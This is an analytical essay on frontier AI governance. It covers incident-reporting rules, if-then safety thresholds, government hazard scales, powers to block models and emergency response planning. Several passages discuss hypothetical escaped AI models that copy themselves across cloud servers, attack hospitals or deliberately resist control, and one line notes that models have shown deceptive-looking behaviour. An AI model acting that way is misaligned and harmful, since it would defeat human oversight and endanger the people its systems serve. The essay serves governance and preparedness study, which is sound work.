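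Zhang and colleagues take the 2025 national plan as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The evidence supports this only in part, because an entry on a list does not describe a scenario or show who would do what. China's binding rules deal mainly with the content and security of public chatbots. Since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, which checks, among other things, whether the model upholds "core socialist values". TC260 has separately listed loss of control and weapons of mass destruction among the risks of AI, but in another non-binding document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concentrates on the first two phases, and compares this focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

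Warnings about an incident follow the rules for cybersecurity. Under reporting measures that took effect in November 2025, most network operators must report a sufficiently serious incident within four hours to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour to the authority for their sector and the police. These are the shortest deadlines in this comparison, but they would apply only if the model's escape qualified as a serious cybersecurity incident.

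The regulator can order a provider to fix a problem or suspend its service. In a wider emergency, local governments can use the powers of the response phase, and the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area. Chinese authorities therefore have the legal power to act quickly, but it is less clear whether officials would receive honest reports. Local authorities concealed the early spread of SARS even though the government had ample emergency powers then too.

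### Who receives a warning and what they may do

| Jurisdiction | Who receives a warning | What that body may lawfully do next |
|---|---|---|
| UK | DSIT or the AI Security Institute, if the developer volunteers it; sector regulators if essential services are disrupted | Coordinate a response through COBR; ministers may make emergency regulations if the legal tests are met |
| California | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Review the report and pass it on; the governor may proclaim an emergency and commandeer property |
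| New York, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Assess developers and publish reports; the attorney general may seek penalties |
| US federal government | NSA and other security agencies, through voluntary access before release | Test the model and prepare defences, but not block its release under the order |
| European Union | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Demand information and test the model; the Commission may restrict or withdraw it and impose fines |
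| China | Usually the provincial internet regulator, within 4 hours for a serious cybersecurity incident | Order repairs or suspend the service; governments may use general emergency powers |

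## The case for commitments triggered by thresholds, made by companies or by law

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a model crosses a stated threshold, which Holden Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that people who expect dangerous AI next year and people who doubt it will ever arrive can still agree on what a company should do if it builds such a model. This argument remains the main defence of safety frameworks. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic.

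Laid out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. A future model may gain a particular dangerous ability, and informed people disagree about when or whether this will happen.
2. They can agree that a model with this ability would need certain safeguards.
3. The ability could appear suddenly, whereas the safeguards may take a long time to develop.
4. Tests can show whether a model is getting close to the ability.
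5. While no model is close, the commitment costs a company little beyond the tests.

Karnofsky concludes that both sides have reason to support the commitment now, and that a company should delay a model if its safeguards are not ready.

Some invented figures show why a sceptic might accept this. Testing costs $5 million a year and the safeguards cost $200 million. A sceptic who sees a 2 per cent chance of the ability appearing within three years expects the commitment to cost:

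3 × $5 million + 0.02 × $200 million = $19 million

A rule that required the safeguards immediately would cost $200 million whatever happened. Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of reaching the threshold expects a commitment triggered by it to cost $175 million, but also expects to need the safeguards.

The compromise works less well if the safeguards take two years to build. The company then has to rely on a forecast and start work before any model reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky counts this planning as a benefit, because a company that expects the ability in a certain number of years can work out how many security staff to hire now. But the sceptic will forecast a later date and hire fewer people, so the compromise narrows the disagreement about timing without ending it.

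### A worked commitment

In Karnofsky's main example, a malicious user asks a model for advice on weapons. The user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

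The company promises to release any such model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and to store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it should not release or even keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared.

In the ideal test, novices would try to make the weapon in a laboratory with the model's help, and researchers would compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes easier substitutes. Novices could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism. A human expert could play the part of a future model by answering novices' questions over a messaging service, and researchers could turn the transcripts into automated tests. The easiest substitute is to ask the model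 questions about biology and chemistry.

Even the laboratory version needs more people than one might expect. If a model really gave novices a 10 per cent chance of success, the probability that all 20 participants in a study would fail is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The researchers would miss the danger about one time in eight. They would need 29 participants to bring that below one in twenty, and each participant might need months.

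Question tests are quick, and a model that can't answer textbook questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser. But a model that answers them all may or may not be one, so companies lose their quickest evidence of safety as models improve. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, like the safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* acknowledges other limits. No test can completely rule out a dangerous ability, since someone may later draw it out with better prompts or tools. A company that keeps its commitments may fall behind one that makes none, so Karnofsky would allow an escape clause for that case. The method is also better suited to sudden catastrophes that safeguards can prevent than to harms that build up through many small incidents. A sequel, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes six abilities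 that might deserve such commitments.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the second premise. It describes commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI model showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since done this, and the post concludes that companies should now pause because nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate. A defender can fairly answer that "what looks like deceptive behaviour" is a poor threshold, since a trivial case would meet it. Still, people agree easily on a threshold when it is distant, and may find reasons to move it as it gets closer. Evidence of how companies have behaved at their own thresholds matters more than what anyone might have promised in 2020.

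### Measuring ability or measuring risk

Karnofsky's tripwire describes what a model can do. A company could instead state how much danger it will accept. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such a limit a risk threshold if the limit puts a number on the likelihood or severity of an outcome.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm. They also consider risk thresholds harder to evaluate reliably.

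Imagine a company that promises its model will cause no more than one additional biological attack in a thousand years, or 0.001 a year on average. It has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack each year, what share of them would get past the safeguards, and how much the model's help would raise their chance of success. Its staff might produce a low and a high estimate:

1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 attacks a year

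10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 attacks a year

The estimates range from a tenth of the limit to a hundred times the limit. Insurers have the same problem with dangers that have no historical record. A capability threshold requires evidence only about how much the model helps, which a company can study in a laboratory.

However, a capability threshold doesn't account for changes in risk that come from outside the model. Karnofsky notes that controls on DNA synthesis might make biological weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. If governments introduced such controls, the risk would fall, but the company would still have to provide the same safeguards. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, the risk would rise even if no model crossed the threshold.

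A capability threshold also involves an implicit judgement about acceptable risk. Somebody has to decide, for example, that a 10 per cent chance of an attempt succeeding is too high but 3 per cent is tolerable, and that decision depends on how many people might try. The Federation of American Scientists complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly stated its "risk appetite", and asked them to express it as likelihood and severity. It also accepted that there was no standard method for measuring such risks, and that too many numbers might encourage companies to tick boxes instead of using judgement. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

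Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and base its decisions mainly on those. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level. The advice is sound, though the first step is subject to all the uncertainty in the estimates above. Its main benefit is that outsiders can see and challenge the judgement.

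### One limit for every company

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on shared limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (*The Next Web*, November 2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had already promised proposals for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by developers and government measures.

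Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers show the model a passage and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities for three words are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is:

(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125)^(−1/3) = 4

A language model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can calculate it with little compute, and it falls smoothly as models grow, so companies or regulators could use it to set a series of thresholds without designing a new test for each danger.

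Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

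Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finding security flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stop at the agreed perplexity and go on making its model more dangerous. Perplexity is also an odd guide to human ability, since language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago.

Perplexity is a less direct indicator of harm than a capability test, which is itself less direct than an estimate of risk. Each step away from harm makes a threshold easier to measure but less informative. A shared limit based on perplexity might still be useful as a signal to test a model more thoroughly, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a model was safe.

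### A hazard scale set by government

Companies still write their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from twelve developers, and nothing ensures that any two developers would judge the same model alike. A company that sets a strict threshold also bears the cost of delayed sales, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough. In the 2024 article, he predicted that developers would test the method first, standards bodies and auditors would follow, and governments might be able to write regulations in about two years. Two years later, in September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for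 mandatory independent audits and freedom for the states to go further.

California's SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their safety frameworks but lets them choose the thresholds. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. The law currently counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it. Changing that figure would bring more or fewer developers under the law, but it would not establish when a model is too dangerous to release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

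*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would have the government set the thresholds instead of companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

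The proposal draws on biosafety levels, as Anthropic did in 2023, and on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories. The department places a facility in Category 3 if an accident could cause significant harm only nearby, in Category 2 if the harm could spread across the site, and in Category 1 if it could reach beyond the site. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 were normally enough for Category 3 and 900 grams for Category 2. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and physicists can calculate how far it would spread, but there is no similar quantity to measure for how much a model would help a terrorist. The amount of help may also change when somebody gives the model better tools.

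Federal examiners would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a company was building a model, but would have no say over its business decisions or the opinions in its products' output. Reviewing safeguards this early partly answers the objection to Anthropic's biosafety analogy that a developer learns how dangerous a model is only after training it. Examiners could at least anticipate a dangerous model and check the security before it was finished.

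The proposal would also require contractors to independently test AI for high-risk military and intelligence work and to disclose known risks. Contractors that knowingly concealed serious dangers could face civil liability, which would give executives a reason to report a bad result even if an examiner had missed it.

### A fictional year with the examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* follows an invented company, Unicorn AI, through a year under a law of this type. Spending and computing power determine which companies the law covers, so Unicorn can tell it is covered without waiting for an official decision. Within 60 days, it files a safety framework with its own capability thresholds. The regulator checks the framework against minimum standards and publishes it, and a team of 10 to 12 examiners starts working at the company.

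Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before using a new model inside the company. Specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test a version without safeguards, using tests that Unicorn has never seen. Unicorn's own staff had judged the model to be just below the threshold for cyberattacks. The specialists have better tools, get further, and find that the model has crossed it.

Unicorn believes its existing safeguards are sufficient, but the examiners disagree. They send a findings letter, and the company has seven days to answer with a plan. Unicorn stops using the model internally, repeats its tests and adds safeguards. Later, the regulator requires every developer to use the better testing method.

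This scenario is more useful than the two in OpenAI's 2023 framework because the company and its overseers reach different conclusions from different tests. The 30-day limit also protects the company from an open-ended review. But Unicorn backs down within a few weeks, and no rival is about to release a similar model. A harder exercise would have Unicorn challenge the finding in court while its investors demanded a launch.

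The scheme is also milder than the November hazard scale. Unicorn writes the thresholds, and the government enforces them above a common minimum. A company that knows its products well may write better tests than an official would, but it can also aim only for the minimum.

### Whether officials know enough

The usual objection to a government scale is that officials lack the expertise to set it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depended on methods that do not yet exist, including tests for severe risks and measures of loss of control and self-improving AI. There is also no established body of certified assessors. The institute expects the work to take several years, which makes the six-month deadline in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* look very optimistic.

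The November proposal replies mainly by appealing to courage. It argues that people who doubt the government can do this have lost faith in the country's ability to do hard things, and that the United States has already learned to control nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. That history is encouraging, but officials writing the upper levels would, like Anthropic in 2023, have little or no experience with the models those levels cover.

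Companies also lack a mature science of dangerous capabilities, as Karnofsky acknowledges, yet they already set thresholds. Both they and government testers have incomplete knowledge, but the companies make money when a model passes. Government testers can also learn the subject. By 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had shown how easily it could get around the safeguards of leading models. In *The Frontier Scenario*, a national laboratory can hire specialists on better terms than the civil service usually offers, and they test every company's models, which gives them a view across the industry that no single developer has.

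This supports government thresholds more than a detailed scale from the start. Officials could begin with the few dangers they already know how to test for, such as cyberattacks, and add levels as testing methods improve. They would still depend on the companies for much of their information, so examiners' access to it may matter more at first than how the levels are worded.

### The power to stop a model

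A threshold in law is of little use if a company can ignore it. In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). By September, senators were negotiating a "duty of care" for developers. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, which Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had asked the Senate not to do.

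The idea has support among Democrats, who retake Congress next year and argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other AI harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). British MPs listed the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law.

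A power to block "unsafe" models lacks a threshold, because terms like "unsafe" and "reasonable steps" leave an official to decide, under pressure and perhaps overnight, what evidence is enough. The official may wait too long out of caution, or may use the power against a company the government dislikes. Developers also can't prepare for a rule if they don't know what would trigger it, which removes much of the benefit Karnofsky saw in advance commitments.

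One remedy is to set a numerical threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the company's bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. These figures specify how severe the harm must be, but an official looking at a worrying test result also needs to know how likely it must be, which brings back the problem with risk thresholds.

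Another remedy is a short list of questions, like the four in the International Health Regulations. Officials might ask whether a model is running outside its developer's control, whether it is attacking other systems, whether the developer has failed to stop it, and whether lives depend on the systems under attack. Two yes answers could justify a temporary order. This test would be crude, but an official could apply it within an hour and a court could review it later.

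*The Frontier Scenario* reserves emergency orders mainly for imminent and severe harm that existing standards did not anticipate, and nobody can write an exact trigger for harm that nobody foresaw. Congress could instead limit the orders themselves by naming who may issue them, requiring written reasons and, as with Britain's emergency regulations, making them lapse unless a court or legislature approves them.

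## The case that the response half is missing

Some researchers accept thresholds and scenarios but think AI governance has copied only the first half of emergency planning and left out the response. A minister with the power to stop a dangerous model still needs people who can find its copies, warn the hospitals it is attacking and get their computers working again. Isaak Mengesha (2026) sets out the argument in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

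Mengesha traces a failure from the developer to the companies that deploy the model, the institutions that depend on it and finally the public. Testing, usage rules, audits and regulation can prevent harm along the way. If they fail, people have to withdraw the faulty model, respond to the incident, coordinate between sectors and manage the crisis. Safety frameworks concentrate on prevention, and few policy proposals deal with coordination or crisis management.

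Even very good prevention sometimes fails. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of serious attempts to misuse a model, and there are 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Mengesha still considers prevention the better investment against threats to human survival, but claims that companies and governments have neglected response for so long that extra effort there may now achieve more.

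The neglect has an economic explanation. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on an emergency team that would reduce the expected damage from incidents by $200 million. If 95 per cent of that damage would fall on other people, the company would save only $10 million and lose money on the team. Executives also have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom to change course and a false alarm is embarrassing. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players stopped contributing enough to avert a disaster when they didn't know where the danger point was. AI developers disagree about where their danger points are, though they have much more at stake than players in a laboratory game.

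### What other fields have standing by

Mengesha points to three fields where people set up ways of coordinating before the next emergency.

The International Atomic Energy Agency helps maintain a common scale that rates nuclear events from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 rates 5 and Chernobyl rates 7. Officials in different countries can use these numbers without first agreeing on what counts as serious. Since 1986 a convention has also required governments to notify others of an accident whose radiation might cross a border.

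For pandemics, the International Health Regulations require each country to keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When one government reports an outbreak, WHO can alert the others through these offices, and each government knows that the rest have received the same warning.

In the United States, a federal agency leads the protection of each critical infrastructure sector. For example, the Department of Energy is responsible for power and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The lead agency meets regularly with owners and operators and shares information about threats, so a water company under attack already knows whom to call.

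Mengesha thinks AI will be harder to fit into such arrangements. If a cyberattack disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems, it would not be obvious who was responsible for responding. The older fields also had decades of incidents to learn from, whereas a severe AI incident might leave little time to learn.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. For example, a developer's plan for an escaped model might rely on a cloud company to shut down its servers, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, so the conflict is visible only to someone who reads both.

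Good plans might earn a company government contracts or access to public computing resources, but Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out. A company could also put up a bond and forfeit it if it failed to act on its own trigger. The bond would help only if somebody could show that the trigger had been met, which is often disputed. Joint exercises, which Mengesha includes among the minimum requirements, would probably expose an empty plan sooner.

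### Rating what a government would need

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues piloted a method for identifying the capabilities a government needs, adapted from the one behind the American Target Capabilities List. Terrorism had dominated that list's scenarios, so they decided which features should vary across their own scenarios before collecting any.

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class it picked three features, called axes, each with two possible values. The axes for loss of control are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. This gives eight combinations per class and 32 in total, and the library contains 28 scenarios. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe.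 Outsiders can see how the team made its selection, but the selection leans towards the worst cases, and other axes would have produced a different library.

The team also listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting an AI system off from computing power. A rater takes one capability and one scenario, answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and gives two scores from 1 to 3:

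- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?
- **Effectiveness:** how much would it improve the outcome, from negligible (1) to major (3)?
- **Externalities:** how much harm would using it do, from low (1) to severe (3)?

In a hypothetical case, an escaped model copies itself onto one cloud company's servers at midnight, and the developer warns the government at 6 a.m. By noon there are copies at five companies in three countries. On the third day, the copies begin to disrupt hospitals.

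A rater considering whether to cut off computing power first looks for the earliest moment when there is a need, the government would know to act, and the action could reach its target. That moment is 6 a.m. The capability is applicable, and its effectiveness scores 3 because all the copies are still in one place. It is necessary because nothing else would stop them running. Externalities score 2 because shutting down the servers would interrupt other customers.

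To judge whether the capability is deployable, the rater considers the last moment before acting becomes less effective or more harmful. In this case, officials have until shortly before noon to find a legal power, reach the cloud company and identify the right servers. They would probably fail without preparation, so the rater judges that the capability is not deployable.

Bringing the relevant departments together is also applicable and necessary. It would help but not end the crisis (2), it would do little harm (1), and a well-run government could do it by noon.

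The government then chooses a decision rule that suits its attitude to risk. These are the rules in the pilot, applied to the invented example:

| Decision rule | What a capability must satisfy | Cutting off computing power | Bringing departments together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Passes | Fails |
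| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens human survival | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A capability's priority is the share of scenarios in which it passes. Without probabilities, every scenario in the library carries the same weight.

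### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Twelve of the 13 had to be prepared in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control (62 per cent) and concentration of power (57 per cent). It was smaller for biological attacks (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions could do part of the work.

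Most decision rules gave a similar ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system in 32 per cent. If the ranking holds up in a larger study, a government could begin with the capabilities that rank high under most rules before deciding how much risk it would accept.

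Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a response really depends on all 12, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that the whole response works is:

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

This resembles Strope's dry dock, which was only as strong as its power plant. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities may in effect have none.

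That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The researchers gave the ratings themselves and guessed how well an action would work if no government had tried it. They also counted a capability as necessary if other measures depended on it, which raises the total. Twelve was the maximum, and one scenario about concentration of power, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability among those rated. The researchers describe their numbers as illustrative and say they are not firmly committed to the particular ranking.

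A complete study would take 1,820 assessments (65 × 28) from each rater or, more realistically, from a large panel sharing the work. The team tried language models as raters but would want to check them against human experts before relying on them. Even a complete study would not show what a particular country can already do, when it should act or how much it should spend. The team's most practical advice is to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now. That costs little, and the reasons for it don't depend on the ratings.

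### Where a warning would get stuck

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) looks for where the US government's response would fail in three hypothetical emergencies: a model escaping control, a foreign power stealing a model's weights, and people using a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. In the first and third, the developer's employees were among the first to see the danger. But President Biden's reporting order, then in force, did not cover warning signs an engineer noticed outside a formal test.

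A junior official who heard about the problem might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why a model that was good at AI research could threaten national security. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline run by people who could recognise an AI emergency, inspectors inside the companies, and an office to write plans and hold drills. Newer incident-reporting laws partly address the question of whom to tell, but a report still has to reach somebody who understands it.

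That person also needs to know when to raise the alarm. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tested them on ten incidents, some of them only alleged. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

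They also identified four faults in existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. One is waiting for confirmed harm even when the danger is already clear. For example, a developer may know that somebody has stolen a model's weights but never learn how the thief used them. Gomez and colleagues would follow the WHO practice of always reporting certain diseases. They would escalate immediately if a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, somebody stole its weights, or its developer lost control of it.

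Another fault is judging incidents one at a time. At the peak, users of the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might not meet a threshold for severe harm, so the rules need to count related cases together. EU rules for financial companies already require this for computer failures with the same cause.

The third fault is using legal tests that a developer can't apply, such as whether an incident has infringed a duty to protect fundamental rights. The fourth is treating continuing harm as a series of separate events. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. With a fixed threshold, such harm would trigger an alarm either constantly or never. Banks watch for unusual rises in fraud above its normal level, and AI companies could do the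 same if they agreed on what to measure.

The proposed criteria also have problems. The assessors rated both the Grok case and the psychological harm case "escalate", although neither reached the required severity in any single category of the scale, so the result depended on their judgement. Another problem is that the first criterion is whether AI caused the incident, and in a real emergency the cause may remain unknown for days. The assessors discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

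*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report from October 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues), describes four exercises in which this uncertainty was central. In each two-hour session, the players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through networks around the world.

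The players wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, and many such experts work for private companies. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a detailed plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down. They thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out. The exercises are useful evidence of what experienced people felt they lacked, but they can't show that these things would have worked.

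A separate RAND paper from the same month outlined how to start planning for loss of control, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published work on emergency powers in September 2025. Mengesha and colleagues find that these two works and the study by Wasil and colleagues each examine one class of threat in depth and leave out the others.

### Institutions that exist before the crisis

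Cooperation between governments is harder still. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements nearly impossible for now. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, and want governments to plan their response before one happens.

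Chatham House compares three crises to see what makes a response work. When the financial crisis of 2007–08 began, central banks and finance ministries already had staff, legal powers and a shared understanding of how bank failures spread, and they acted quickly. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had come too late. The recently created National Cyber Security Centre worked informally with private experts, and an independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web domain.

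The third case, Covid-19, went badly. WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, but it could not make governments act together, and their policies varied widely. The health regulations WHO was using, which Mengesha recommends as a model, provided a channel for the warning but did little to produce a joint response. An AI equivalent would therefore need more than a duty to notify.

Mengesha and colleagues cite the Chatham House paper as evidence that governments built their response networks during these crises. But according to that paper, governments mainly relied on existing institutions in the financial crisis.

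Chatham House recommends drafting AI agreements now and keeping them ready for use. American-led negotiators did this with limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the limits in 2016. The paper also calls for emergency lines between governments, tools for shutting models down, and formal crisis duties for AI safety institutes. Governments should write down the conditions that activate emergency powers, and courts should be able to review their use. Three crises are too few to prove that such preparations would work, but most of them take few resources compared with improvising.

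### Incidents too fast or too final for a response

All of these proposals assume that somebody will have time to respond. Suppose the number of copies of an escaped model doubles every two hours, starting from one. There would be 8 copies after six hours and 4,096 after a day. If a developer took the full 24 hours California allows for urgent reports, officials would face a much larger problem than if it had reported immediately. In practice the copies would probably spread more slowly, because a large model needs expensive specialised chips, but official deadlines still look long.

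Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. For accidents, such as AI agents draining a financial market of cash, the answer would be an automatic circuit-breaker. American stock exchanges already have one. When the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, a threshold people set in advance, a computer normally stops trading for 15 minutes.

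Gruetzemacher wants officials to authorise increasingly drastic measures against an AI system that deliberately resists control, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and even power supplies. The drastic measures could kill people, so human approval makes sense. But a hostile system may cause harm as quickly as an accident, and nobody may know which it is in the first hours. Governments would do better to automate the mildest measures in both cases and keep human approval for the rest. They would also have to limit false alarms, because a hospital that keeps losing a useful system will soon ask for an exemption.

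Even after the system was stopped, officials would have to find any dormant copies before reconnecting the networks, or the incident could start again.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control predicts that it will happen "gradually, and then suddenly", which would leave time for warnings. This is plausible, but too uncertain to justify planning only for slow incidents. Many players in the RAND exercises thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the time they learned what they were facing. The organisers had written a scenario in which the agents had already spread worldwide, so the players' view is better evidence about the consequences of late detection than about AI incidents in general.

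Irreversible events are a harder problem. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, and Wasil and colleagues conclude that preparation for a theft should be mainly preventive. Gruetzemacher similarly concludes that no response plan would help if people could never regain control of an AI system, so engineers should build in physical limits beforehand, such as a way to shut down power stations by hand. The objection holds in these cases, where the useful work is prevention, even if its advocates call it resilience.

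However, some of the harm that follows an irreversible leak can still be avoided. A terrorist with a stolen model would still have to make and release a pathogen, and doctors could treat patients and isolate the infected. Preparation can also make drastic measures easier to use. Officials will be more willing to cut power to a region's data centres if they know its hospitals have working generators and enough fuel.

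## The case against treating AI as a coming emergency

Plans for responding to an escaped model do not address whether anyone should build such models. Critics of preparedness consider this omission typical of the method. They also argue that it gives sudden disasters more attention than slow harms, and that it lets a small group of experts and companies decide what counts as an emergency.

Much of this criticism comes from social scientists who studied planning for war, terrorism and disease, so applying it to AI takes some extrapolation. It is also fairly mild. Collier and Lakoff want to understand how officials came to treat certain events as threats, and they make no "blanket denunciations" of the resulting measures. Lakoff told Nucho that tools such as vulnerability assessment might help communities adapt to climate change. Anderson warns against "facile denunciation" and prefers to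 ask whose lives a plan protects and whose it abandons.

### Preparing for a danger that somebody is creating

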